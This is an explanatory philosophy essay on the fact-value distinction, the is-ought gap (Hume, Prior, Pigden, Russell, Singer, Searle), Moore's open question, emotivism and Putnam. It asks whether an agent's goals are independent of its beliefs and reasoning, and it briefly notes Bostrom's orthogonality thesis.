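# The fact-value distinction and whether an agent's goals can be separated from its beliefs and reasoning

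## What does it mean to separate goals from beliefs and reasoning?

The fact-value distinction is the claim that statements about how things are differ in kind from statements about what is good, right or worth wanting. Applied to an agent, meaning anything that acts for ends of its own, it suggests that what the agent wants is separate from what it believes and how well it reasons. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether this separation is real. Some hold that an agent can use its knowledge and intelligence to pursue whatever goals it happens to have. Others hold that an agent that understood enough, or reasoned well enough, would come to want certain things and give up others.

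In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant compared the instructions a physician follows to make a patient healthy with those a poisoner follows to make sure that a victim dies. He called the two sets "to this extent of equal worth", because each serves its purpose perfectly. The physician and the poisoner may have read the same books and may both know exactly what a given drug does. Kant added that because parents do not know what their children will want in later life, they have them learn many skills that would serve all sorts of ends, but commonly neglect to teach them which ends are worth having.

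### The basic terms

The physician and the poisoner share many beliefs but differ in a desire. A belief represents the world as being a certain way and is defective if the world is otherwise. A desire, in the broad sense philosophers use, is any state that pushes an agent towards making something the case. Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires are meant to change the world to match them, a contrast usually called direction of fit. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains this contrast by what each state is for.

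Desire is harder to define than this suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held kind of theory ties it to action. In the version that the philosopher Michael Smith defends, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes such an account as defining desire by the role it plays together with belief, regardless of how it feels. Because this definition of desire mentions belief, separating the two has to mean that one can vary while the other stays fixed, not that each can be explained without mentioning the other. The poisoner's aim, for example, might change overnight without any change in what he knows about pharmacology. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) also describes a rival conception, in which desires are positive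 evaluations of their objects. If to want something is to judge it good, the line between wanting and believing is less clear.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. The poisoner may want the death only to get an inheritance. He and the physician may share many instrumental goals, since both want accurate scales, pure ingredients and a patient who swallows the dose. Two agents who agree about what to do next may therefore have different final goals.

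Rationality divides in a similar way. Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. Kant states its central rule in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an older English translation of the same book. The rule is that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his power, so far as reason decides his conduct. A poisoner who muddles the dose breaks this rule. Substantive rationality is more demanding because it judges final goals themselves, not only their consistency and the beliefs behind them. Kant believed in this standard too. He thought reason also issues a categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever one wants, which a poisoner violates even if he gets the dose right. His remark about equal worth therefore applies only to rules of skill.

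The word "reason" also has two uses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of acting, whether or not it moves the agent. A motivating reason is the psychological state that explains why an agent acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case her motivating reason is her wish to enrich him and her belief that the tax will do so. Not everyone accepts that motivating reasons are states of mind. Jonathan Dancy uses the two labels only to distinguish the question of whether a consideration favours the act from the question of whether the agent acted on it. On either view, explaining an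 action is different from justifying it.

### Five claims

"Goals are independent of beliefs and reasoning" can mean at least five things, and people often treat an argument for one as if it supported another.

The logical claim is that no "ought" follows from an "is". For example, facts about arsenic, however many, do not by themselves imply anything about whether anyone ought to administer it. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap or, after a much-disputed paragraph by the philosopher David Hume, Hume's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* lists R. M. Hare among those who endorse it. Its best-known opponent is John Searle, who tried in 1964 to derive an "ought" from the fact that someone has made a promise. The dispute is about which sentences follow from which, so it would make sense even if no one ever acted on any of them.

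The motivational claim is a psychological one, that no belief moves an agent without a distinct desire. It is the core of the Humean theory of motivation, which also holds that no belief can produce or replace a desire by itself. Smith defends this theory, but John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon think that a judgement about what is good, or about what one has reason to do, can lead to action without any prior desire.

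The rational claim is that a desire can be contrary to reason only through false belief or incoherence. If a man wants to drink from a bottle because he thinks it holds gin, but it holds petrol, we may call his desire unreasonable, though Hume would insist that strictly the mistake is in his judgement. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences. Hume's own version was narrower than the modern one and allowed only two cases, a mistake about whether a thing exists and a mistake about how to get it. His interpreters still disagree over whether he thought it contrary to reason even to ignore the known means to one's end. Kant rejects the rational claim because he thinks some aims are contrary to reason however well informed and consistent the agent is.

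The attributional claim is that an agent's behaviour determines its beliefs and its desires separately. The difficulty is that the same act can fit different combinations of the two. A nurse who gives a patient arsenic may want him dead and know what the cup contains, or may want him well and think it is medicine. The same problem arises when beliefs and desires are measured numerically. Suppose an agent values a gamble that yields either a prize or nothing at *p* × *u*, where *p* is its credence that it will win (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) and *u* is the prize's utility (a number for how strongly it wants the prize). If the gamble is worth 4 to the agent, its credence could be 0.5 and the utility 8, or its credence could be 0.8 and the utility 5. Frank Ramsey and later the statistician Leonard Savage argued that a rich enough pattern of consistent choices does determine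 credences and utilities separately. Savage's method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent whichever way the world turns out, and the economist Robert Aumann objected to that assumption.

The last claim is the combinatorial one, that nearly any capability can go with nearly any final goal. Its best-known form is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), using "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how common they are or how easily anyone could build one. An early opposing view appears in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates argues that knowledge of good and evil determines what a person will pursue.

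| Claim | In one line | Typical defender | Typical opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | No "ought" follows from an "is" | R. M. Hare | John Searle |
| Motivational | No belief moves an agent without a distinct desire | Michael Smith | John McDowell |
| Rational | Reason can fault a desire only for false belief or incoherence | David Hume, who allowed only the fault of false belief | Kant |
| Attributional | Behaviour fixes an agent's beliefs and desires as separate quantities | Leonard Savage | Robert Aumann |
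| Combinatorial | Nearly any capability can go with nearly any final goal | Bostrom | Plato's Socrates, if his view extends to every possible mind |

These claims all come from Hume, but they are more logically independent than that shared origin suggests. The logical and motivational claims, for example, differ in what they say about a woman who lifts a cup and learns that the liquid in it would scald her. No statement about temperature entails that she ought to put the cup down, yet the belief may well make her do so. Hume himself, in a passage on the influence of belief, treats beliefs about coming pain as causes of aversion. A defender of the motivational claim will answer that the aversion is then a separate desire that moves her, or that she wanted to avoid pain all along. That may be right, but it is a claim about what caused her action, and the is-ought gap, which is a rule about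 valid inference, does not support it. One could fully accept that rule and still think, with McDowell, that some beliefs move people unaided.

A case that Bostrom takes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows that the combinatorial claim could also be true even if the rational claim is false. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false belief about Tuesdays, and once Tuesday arrives the agony matters to him as much as it would to anyone. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. If he was right, the rational claim is false, because a preference can be irrational without resting on a factual mistake or an inconsistency. The combinatorial claim could still be true, because criticising an agent as irrational does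 not show that it could not exist. The man might still be an excellent planner who schedules every painful operation for a Tuesday.

### Socrates on knowledge and wrongdoing

The older opposing view is that nobody knowingly does wrong. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates starts from the common belief that someone can know what is best and do something else, because passion, pleasure or fear drags his knowledge about like a slave. He asks why people who believe this call some pleasures bad. They can point only to later disease, poverty and other pains, or to the loss of greater pleasures. They call surgery and hard training good because of the health and relief that follow. So by their own account the good is the pleasant and the bad is the painful. Their claim that a man did evil because pleasure overcame him then becomes the claim that he did evil because good overcame him. This sounds absurd,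 and can only mean that he accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. Socrates explains this as an error of measurement. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do, and an art of measuring would correct the illusion. He concludes that what people call weakness is ignorance and that, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation, "no one willingly goes after evil or what he thinks to be evil".

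The argument depends heavily on its premise that the pleasant is the good, which provides a single scale for comparing options. Without such a scale, a bad choice need not be a mismeasurement. Protagoras at first resists the premise, saying that some pleasant things are not good, and Socrates offers his imagined opponents the chance to take it back. The argument is also hard to use against the combinatorial claim, because everyone in the dialogue already pursues pleasure and avoids pain. Knowledge tells them which option holds more of what they were seeking, but the argument doesn't show how knowledge could give that aim to an agent that lacked it. A Humean could accept most of the argument and describe it as a shared desire combined with accurate calculation. Kant likewise thought we may presuppose that every dependent rational being aims at happiness, but he still classed advice about how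 to reach it as hypothetical, because it commands an action only as a means.

Hare revived the Socratic conclusion in the twentieth century on different grounds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out. He argued that "ought" judgements function to guide conduct, so sincerely thinking "I ought to do this" involves assenting to the command "Let me do this". On his view, anyone who sincerely assents to that command will obey it when the time comes, if able. Someone who doesn't act either was unable to or was using "ought" only to report what other people think. This is an extreme form of moral judgement internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily moved, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalism denies this. Hare's position also shows that the five claims fit badly into two camps, because he defended the is-ought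 gap while holding that people always act on their sincere moral judgements when they can.

A good deal of ordinary experience counts against Hare. J. L. Austin described a college dinner where an ice-cream dessert is served in segments, one per guest. He is tempted to take two and does, perhaps against his principles, but without losing control of himself or snatching at the dish. Neither of Hare's explanations seems to fit. Donald Davidson, who was certain that such actions occur, tried to explain them while keeping a principle that links judgement to motive, namely that a person who judges one act better than another wants to do it more. He distinguished this outright judgement from a conditional one, that the act is better in light of all the considerations at hand. Austin can make the conditional judgement that taking one segment is better without making the outright one.

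Davidson's solution is more cautious than denying that judgements about what is best have a special influence on action. That denial would answer Socrates quickly but, as Hare had already pointed out, it would also mean that thinking an act the best available and not doing it is no odder than thinking a stone the roundest nearby and picking up a different one.

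## Can an "ought" be derived from an "is"?

Hume's Law takes its name from the last paragraph of the first section of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume writes that in every moral system he has read, the author starts by proving that God exists or by observing human affairs, in sentences that use "is" and "is not". Then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", Hume thinks writers should explain how they deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind, a deduction that seems to him "altogether inconceivable". He adds that attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality" and let us see that reason does not perceive the difference between vice and virtue.

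### How to read Hume's paragraph

Most twentieth-century readers thought that Hume was stating a rule of logic. *"Is" and "Ought" in Hume's and Kant's Philosophy* (Osmola and Załuski, 2017) describes the very different lessons these readers drew from it. The most radical concluded that nobody can build an ethical system, while others thought that definitions, or the rules of an institution, might still let us derive an "ought" from an "is". Some interpreters read Hume's paragraph as a demand for an explanation rather than a rule. On their view, Hume objects to authors who move from "is" to "ought" without noticing, and leaves open whether a more careful author could justify the step.

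Another reading starts from the section's title, "Moral Distinctions Not deriv'd from Reason". Hume was attacking rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth, who held that reason can recognise objective moral laws and that recognising them gives us reason to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some interpreters therefore take the paragraph to be about how people first discover virtue and vice. On this reading, discovering them requires feelings of approval or disapproval as well as knowledge of the facts. Someone who has acquired the ideas of virtue and vice through these feelings may then infer from a trait's effects on observers that it is a virtue. Hume often makes such inferences himself, which would be inconsistent if he thought them all fallacious.

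Charles Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011) combines the logical reading with the attack on rationalism. The orthodox view in Hume's day was that one could demonstrate moral truths from self-evident axioms. Hume believed that his argument from motivation, earlier in the section, had shown that no substantial moral claim is itself self-evident. But one might still try to deduce morality from self-evident axioms that are not moral, as Hobbes, Spinoza and Locke had suggested. The is-ought paragraph rules out such a deduction. This reading seems the most convincing because it explains why Hume thought a small remark about deduction could subvert whole systems. It also explains why he did not argue for the remark, since logicians of the time taught as a commonplace that a valid conclusion contains nothing that was not already in the premises.

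Pigden adds that Hume's remark is only about logic. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is valid because of what "bachelor" means, but its logical form does not guarantee the conclusion, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. Adding the definition of "bachelor" as a premise would make the argument about Fritz logically valid. If moral words have similar definitions, facts and definitions together could yield moral conclusions that facts alone could not. Hume defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. G. E. Moore later used his open-question argument to argue that no such definition can succeed.

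### Prior's dilemma

The gap between "is" and "ought" is hard to state even as a point of pure logic. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published counterexamples that use only elementary rules. His most famous one starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. Any statement P implies "P or Q", whatever Q is, so it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

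If this disjunction is a moral statement, then a moral conclusion has followed from a fact about tea, and the gap is crossed. If it is not a moral statement, then we can use it as a premise without bringing in any morality, and add the factual premise that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. These two premises entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because Q follows from "P or Q" and "not P". That is a moral conclusion, so the gap is crossed again. The premises of this second argument are not all true, but the inference is still valid.

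One could try to escape the dilemma by rejecting the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, as some logicians do because they want premises to be relevant to conclusions in a stricter sense than ordinary logic requires. But Humberstone's *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024) gives a version of the dilemma that doesn't use this step. Let F be a factual statement and E an ethical one, and assume that denying a non-ethical statement always gives another non-ethical statement. If "E or F" is ethical, then a factual statement entails an ethical one, because "E or F" follows from F. If "E or F" is non-ethical, so is its denial. That denial entails "not E", which must also be non-ethical if non-ethical statements never entail ethical ones. But then "not not E" is non-ethical too, and it entails E, which is ethical.

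If mixed sentences are also put into a third class, neither factual nor moral, the is-ought gap would not apply to them. That would exclude sentences such as "If Jones borrowed the money, he ought to repay it", which is the sort of claim the writers Hume criticized would have liked to prove.

Prior anticipated the objection that his conclusion has no moral force, since nobody who accepts the fact about tea learns anything about New Zealanders. He replied that the same sentence can have moral force when it is derived from other premises. Suppose that anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot, and that all New Zealanders drink tea. The disjunction follows from these premises too, and here its moral half does matter. So we cannot simply classify the sentence as non-moral.

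### Conservative logic and hedgehogs

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, answered Prior by arguing that whether "ought" occurs vacuously in a conclusion depends on the inference. An expression occurs vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument if replacing it with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. Pigden holds that a predicate or sentence can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it already occurs in the premises. He calls this principle the conservativeness of logic, and the is-ought gap is one instance of it.

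The inference from "tea-drinking is common" to "tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" stays valid if we replace "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", so its moral words are vacuous. When the disjunction is a premise alongside the claim that tea-drinking is not common, the same replacement would lose the conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so that argument has a moral premise. Prior also infers "If church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent" from "Undertakers are church officers". The moral words are vacuous here too, because the inference stays valid if we replace "ought to be reverent" with "keep hedgehogs" throughout the conclusion.

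Pigden's repair requires him to deny that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, is really logic, and he does. Deontic logic treats "ought" as a logical word like "all" or "not", and in most versions it is a logical truth that whatever is obligatory is permissible. A logical truth follows from any premise, including "grass is green". Yet "permissible" is not vacuous in this one, since replacing it with "forbidden" produces a falsehood. Gerhard Schurz (1997) avoided this problem by treating "ought" as a logical word and asking whether the words it governs can be replaced without making the inference invalid. The disjunction still follows from the tea premise if it says that New Zealanders ought to be praised and pampered. But Schurz needs to know beforehand which words are normative, and the two sides often disagree about that.

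### Barriers and the case of "ought implies can"

Prior's trick also works against principles that hardly anyone wants to give up, such as the claim that statements about the past never entail statements about the future. "It rained yesterday" entails "Either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow". If this second sentence counts as a statement about the future, the principle fails. If it doesn't, the principle still fails, because we can add "It did not rain yesterday" and conclude that it will rain tomorrow. Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, took this as a sign that such principles need to be stated more carefully, and looked for one treatment that would cover them all.

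They classified sentences by whether they stay true when one alters a model, which formally describes a way things could be and includes a standard that picks out the acceptable possibilities. A descriptive sentence stays true however one alters the standard. For every model in which a normative sentence is true, some alteration makes it false. On these definitions, no consistent set of descriptive sentences entails a normative one. The tea disjunction is not a counterexample because it belongs to neither class. But Peter Vranas pointed out that "All citizens ought to vote" also belongs to neither class. Their logic treats it as the claim that each person either is not a citizen or ought to vote, which is a disjunction of the same mixed kind. This version of Hume's Law is therefore too weak, because it leaves out an ordinary moral claim.

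Schurz raised a different difficulty, that their result did not cover arguments combining obligation with possibility. The best-known such argument is George Mavrodes's (1964). Many moral philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so if Jones ought to pay, he is able to pay. It follows that if Jones is unable to pay, it is not the case that he ought to. The argument goes from a plain fact about Jones to a conclusion about his duties.

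A defender of the gap might answer that the conclusion only denies a duty and so is not really moral. In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), Gillian Russell shows that the same principle also supports an inference with no negation in it. When the principle is applied to "not p" instead of p, it becomes: if "not p" is impossible, then it is not the case that "not p" ought to be. But "not p" is impossible just when p is necessary, and it is not the case that "not p" ought to be just when p is permissible. So whatever is necessary is permissible. Pigden would say that none of these arguments is logically valid, since he counts only first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "not" and the like. Russell thinks this is too restrictive for the ordinary sense in which one thing follows from another.

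Russell instead restricts Hume's law, by analogy with sentences that use the word "I". David Lewis imagined two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest. In Russell's version, each god knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here", but neither can deduce which god he is. An "I" sentence usually doesn't follow from such truths, because a change of speaker could make it false while leaving them true. But if all gods live on mountains, each god can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain", because the premise ensures that this sentence is true whoever says it.

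For "ought" she uses models with a set *W* of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a non-empty subset *S* of "superb" worlds. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every world in *S*, and "p is permissible" is true if p holds in at least one of them. To shift a model is to choose a different non-empty subset of *W* as *S* and leave everything else alone. A sentence is normative if there is at least one model in which it is true and a shift makes it false. Her theorem is then:

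An argument from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion is invalid unless the conclusion is true in every shift of every model of the premises.

To prove this, suppose some model of the premises has a shift in which the conclusion is false. Shifting cannot affect non-normative premises, so they are still true in the shifted model. Since the premises are true there and the conclusion is false, the argument is invalid.

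"All citizens ought to vote" now counts as normative, and so does the tea disjunction. The inference from the fact about tea falls under the exception, because no choice of superb worlds changes what the English drink. When the disjunction is a premise, the premises taken together are normative. Mavrodes' argument also falls under the exception. If Jones pays in no possible world, he pays in no superb one, so no choice of *S* makes it true that he ought to pay.

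The theorem, however, does not rule out any valid argument from non-normative premises. If such an argument is valid, its conclusion is true wherever its premises are, including in every shifted model, so it falls under the exception. The theorem is still useful as a description of what such arguments are like. The same definitions also yield a sharper result. Suppose that p is a sentence with no moral words in it, and that the non-normative premises are compatible with there being a possible world in which p is false. If that world is made the only superb one, the premises remain true, but it is no longer the case that p ought to be. Factual premises therefore entail "it ought to be that p" only if they entail that p could not have been false. If an agent has two courses open to it, no set of facts that leaves both open entails that it ought to take one rather than the other. This is close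 to what most people have in mind when they quote Hume, and Prior's examples are not counterexamples to it.

### Singer's reformulation

Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, reaches a similar position by noting that Hume's moralist presumably wanted to find out how people ought to act in the world his premises describe. Prior's disjunction gives no such guidance, because its moral half matters only in a world where the English don't drink tea. Singer therefore concludes that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a *relevantly* normative conclusion, meaning one with normative implications for the possibilities the premises describe.

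To make this precise, Singer borrows a semantics from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The content of a sentence is a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible world *w* and a norm *n*, which is a complete plan for what to do in any situation. "Snow is white" contains every pair whose world has white snow, regardless of the norm. "Snow is white or Mark ought to cook" also contains pairs whose world lacks white snow, but only if the norm requires Mark to cook. A sentence is norm-invariant if, whenever it contains a world paired with one norm, it contains that world paired with every norm. Singer proves that if an argument is valid and its premises are norm-invariant and consistent, then the premises and conclusion taken together are also norm-invariant. This is because the conclusion of a valid argument contains every pair that the premises have in common, so adding it to the premises leaves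 their combined content unchanged.

His example of Rachel, who is wondering whether to give to charity, shows why this matters to someone deliberating. Her state of mind leaves open many pairs, including one in which the norm requires her to give and another in which it allows her not to. Both are compatible with the facts she accepts, and so with the conclusion of any valid argument from those facts. She can therefore accept the whole argument and still be undecided about whether to give.

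Gibbard suggested limiting the gap to conclusions whose main operator is "ought", but a verb invented by Gideon Rosen provides a counterexample. To "flurg" is to do something that one ought not to do in front of children. If Lauren is in front of children, it follows that she ought not to flurg, and this conclusion has the form Gibbard specified. Singer's account can also handle this case, because the conclusion doesn't help Lauren. She would already need to know which acts are wrong in front of children to know what counts as flurging. Pigden can reply instead that the inference is not valid by logic alone, since it needs the definition of "flurg" as a premise, and that definition contains an "ought".

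Singer's result for "ought implies can" depends on which norms we allow. If we allow norms that require the impossible, the inference from "Jones cannot pay" to "it is not the case that Jones ought to pay" is invalid. If we don't, the inference is valid, but it rules out no norm that we hadn't already excluded.

Singer and Pigden protect the is-ought gap by letting a sentence's status change from one argument to the next. A critic could object to this with some justification, but Prior's dilemma leaves little choice. As Singer points out, if every sentence belongs permanently to one of two classes, "P or Q" will cause trouble in either class.

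### Searle's promise

Prior's conclusions were strange on purpose. Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), offered an example from ordinary life, with a conclusion that people actually care about. It has five steps:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith the money.
3. Jones thereby placed himself under an obligation to pay.
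4. Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

Searle connects the steps of his argument with premises that he considers factual or true by definition. To get from Jones's words to a promise, he adds that anyone who utters such words under certain conditions makes a promise, and that those conditions obtain. An actor on stage would not meet them. To get from the promise to an obligation, he adds that anyone who makes a promise places themselves under an obligation to do the thing promised. The remaining steps hold if other things are equal. Jones may have a more urgent duty that overrides this one, but Searle answers that an obligation must exist before it can be overridden.

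The usual reply is that the institution of promising supplies an unstated evaluative premise. In chess, a player whose king is in check ought to get it out of check. This follows from the position and the rules, but it means only that the rules require it. Someone who thinks chess is a waste of time can agree and still stop playing. Similarly, an anthropologist could report that Jones did what these people call promising and that, according to them, he ought to pay, without thinking that he ought to. Searle replied that the original argument is still valid when we take its words literally, even though it can also be restated as a report of this kind.

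That is true, but it moves the disagreement back to step 2. If "Jones promised" means only that he did what the local practice counts as promising, it follows from the facts, but the conclusion is only that the practice requires him to pay. If it means that he bound himself in a way that gives him a real duty, the obligation follows, but it is doubtful that facts about words and customs can establish that he promised. Sikora (1975) took the second view. He agreed that promising entails at least a prima facie obligation, one that holds unless something overrides it, but denied that we can determine on purely factual grounds that a person has promised.

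The formal results do not settle the matter. Jones can say the words and not pay, so by Russell's test something in Searle's premises must be normative. The obvious candidate is the claim that promises create obligations, because a shift to superb worlds in which people break their promises makes it false. Searle could answer that no such shift is legitimate, since anyone who thinks promises do not bind misunderstands what a promise is. Russell builds "ought implies can" into her models by requiring every superb world to be possible, and Searle might ask to have his principle built in too. But his principle seems less secure than hers. A person can understand promising and still ask whether anyone should take part in it, whereas it is hard to see what it would mean to demand the impossible of Jones. Even if Searle is right about the meaning of "promise", he has shown only that definitions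 can connect facts to duties, which Hume, on Pigden's reading, never denied.

### What the gap shows about agents

Pigden points out that no set of premises that leaves out hedgehogs entails anything substantial about them, yet nobody concludes that hedgehogs are unknowable or that there are no facts about them. In *Barriers to Entailment* (2025), his review of Russell's 2023 book of the same name, he makes the same point about her other barriers. We cannot deduce the future from the past, but it does not follow that claims about the future are neither true nor false. The is-ought gap therefore gives no support to non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express feelings or commands and are not true or false. Non-cognitivism would imply such a gap, but the conservativeness of logic already explains it.

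The gap also doesn't show that reasoning leaves an agent's goals unchanged. Rachel's argument failed to move her because she had not yet connected any fact to a decision. If she already thinks she ought to give if a small donation would save a life, then on learning that it would, she can deduce that she ought to give. The theorems also apply only to deductive arguments. We form reasonable beliefs about tomorrow's weather without deducing them from today's, and someone who thinks that moral knowledge comes from experience, or from weighing particular cases, can say something similar about values. A belief may also cause a desire directly, as with the scalding cup.

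Beliefs are also subject to norms, which is a further reason for caution about using Hume's paragraph to separate goals from intelligence. We say that a doctor ought to believe what the test results support, and that someone who accepts two premises ought not to reject what obviously follows from them. The gap between "is" and "ought" applies to these claims too. If the results strongly support a diagnosis, it does not follow by logic alone that the doctor ought to believe it, any more than it follows that the doctor ought to treat the patient. A valid argument guarantees only that its conclusion is true if its premises are. Whether a person should accept the conclusion or give up a premise is a separate question about what they ought to believe.

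If the is-ought gap proved that no goal is contrary to reason, it would also prove that no belief is, and an agent that ignored all its evidence would be beyond rational criticism. Few people who cite Hume on goals would accept that, and Hume himself did not. He thought that reason can condemn an opinion but not a passion, because an opinion represents something and can fail to match it, whereas a passion represents nothing. This claim about what desires are needs a separate argument.

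## Are facts and values distinct?

Whether "good" can be defined in terms of plain facts, as "bachelor" can, is a question about meaning. A more basic question is what values are. The is-ought gap doesn't settle either question, since someone can accept that no "ought" follows from an "is" and still think that values are a special kind of fact.

The answers affect what an agent could know. If goodness is a real property of things, an agent that knew everything would know which things are good. If calling something good only expresses an attitude towards it, there is no such fact to know, and two agents could agree on every fact while one approved of torture and the other condemned it.

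### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore believed that goodness is a real property but not one that any science studies. His target in *Principia Ethica* (1903) was naturalism, which identifies goodness with some natural property such as being pleasant or being highly evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out his argument, which goes roughly like this:

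1. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant".
2. Then "pleasure is good" means only that pleasure is pleasure, and anyone who calls something pleasant but not good contradicts himself.
3. But "pleasure is good" is a substantive claim, and people can dispute it without contradicting themselves.
4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. The same reasoning works for every other natural property, because we can always ask whether something that has the property is good.
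6. So goodness is not a natural property.

A naturalist may object that step 3 begs the question, since anyone who thinks "good" means "pleasant" will deny that anything is left to dispute. Correct definitions can also be surprising, because we often use a concept without fully knowing what it involves. Moore's defenders reply that after enough reflection a correct definition stops looking like a substantive claim, and that this never happens with "good". For example, someone who has believed for forty years that only pleasure is good can still understand what his opponents are denying.

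Step 6 is more vulnerable. People had the concept of water long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and they could have sensibly asked whether water was H2O, although it was. Naturalists such as Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon think goodness might similarly turn out to be a natural property, even though no definition of "good" mentions it. On their view, Moore showed at most that two concepts are different, and wrongly inferred that the properties are different too.

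Derek Parfit argued that to be water is to have whatever property explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which chemists discovered is the property of being H2O. To be good, he thought, is not to have whatever property plays some such role. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons supported a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. If people on another planet use the word "water" for a different liquid that fills their lakes, they do not disagree with us when they deny that water is H2O. Now suppose that a tendency to promote happiness regulates our use of "good", while conformity to certain rules regulates theirs. When we call a kind lie good and they deny it, we seem to disagree, but if "good" worked like "water", we would only be talking about different things.

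This makes the comparison with water doubtful, if we can trust our sense that the two planets disagree. But even if Moore's argument succeeds, it does not show that values are unknowable. He thought we know the basic truths about goodness without inferring them from anything else. He also remarked that people are very seldom indifferent to what they judge good, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he did not think this was always true. So his view allows for an agent that knows what is good but doesn't care about it.

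### Emotivism and prescriptivism

Several philosophers accepted Moore's argument but explained it differently. They thought that no description can mean the same as "good" because calling something good does more than describe it. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer claimed that moral words only express feelings and do not name properties. On this theory, called emotivism, saying "You were wrong to steal that money" states no fact beyond "You stole that money".

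The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes how Stevenson, an American philosopher, developed emotivism into an account of moral argument. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. If one member of a couple thinks their anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July, they disagree in belief, because they cannot both be right. If one wants to dine somewhere with music and the other wants somewhere quiet, they disagree in attitude, because they cannot both get what they want. In another of Stevenson's examples, a boy agrees with his mother about the dangers of football but wants to play anyway.

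Most moral disputes involve disagreement about both facts and values. A union and a company that argue about wages may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or about how much the company can afford. Evidence might settle those questions, and that might end the dispute. But Stevenson thought the dispute is a moral one because one side favours higher wages and the other opposes them. If they still differ once they agree on the facts, there may be no rational way to resolve their disagreement.

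Stevenson also described a chess expert who opens weakly against a novice. The expert may think the move is strong, or he may know that it is weak and want to give his opponent a chance. We can imagine his beliefs staying the same while his desire to win changes, or the reverse. This is close to the idea that goals and beliefs are separate, but Stevenson thought that they influence each other. For example, employees who learn how much their chief executive earns may start to disapprove of her, and people who want another drink may persuade themselves that the pub closes late.

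Prescriptivism, Hare's theory that moral judgements work like commands, leaves more room for reasoning, because anyone who calls one act wrong must say the same of any act that is like it in the relevant respects. Hare applied the theory to words such as "kind", which he thought have both an evaluative and a descriptive meaning. The evaluative meaning is the approval that usually goes with the word. The descriptive meaning is a rule that determines which behaviour the word applies to, and a person could learn this rule without feeling the approval.

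If Ayer, Stevenson and Hare were right, a well-informed agent that approves of torture need not be ignorant of anything. But learning more might still change its attitudes, as it did with the employees.

### Values in science

These theories assume that we can identify the facts before asking what attitude to take to them. Hilary Putnam attacked this assumption in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). He argued that scientists must judge which theories are simple, coherent or elegant, and that these are value judgements. One might answer that scientists have just learned from experience to trust simplicity as a sign of truth. But as First Things' *Fact/Value Dichotomy* reports, Putnam thought that we cannot check how often the simpler theory is true without relying on the same values to judge which theories are true.

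This is a good objection to Ayer, who placed value judgements outside the scope of argument, because the choice between scientific theories would then be outside it too. It is a weaker objection to separating goals from knowledge. *A split path to a single unified truth*, Times Higher Education's review of Putnam's book, concedes that simplicity is "not yet an ethical value". Kant's physician and his poisoner both want a simple and coherent theory of how the drug works. Any agent that reasons well may need such standards, whatever its goals are.

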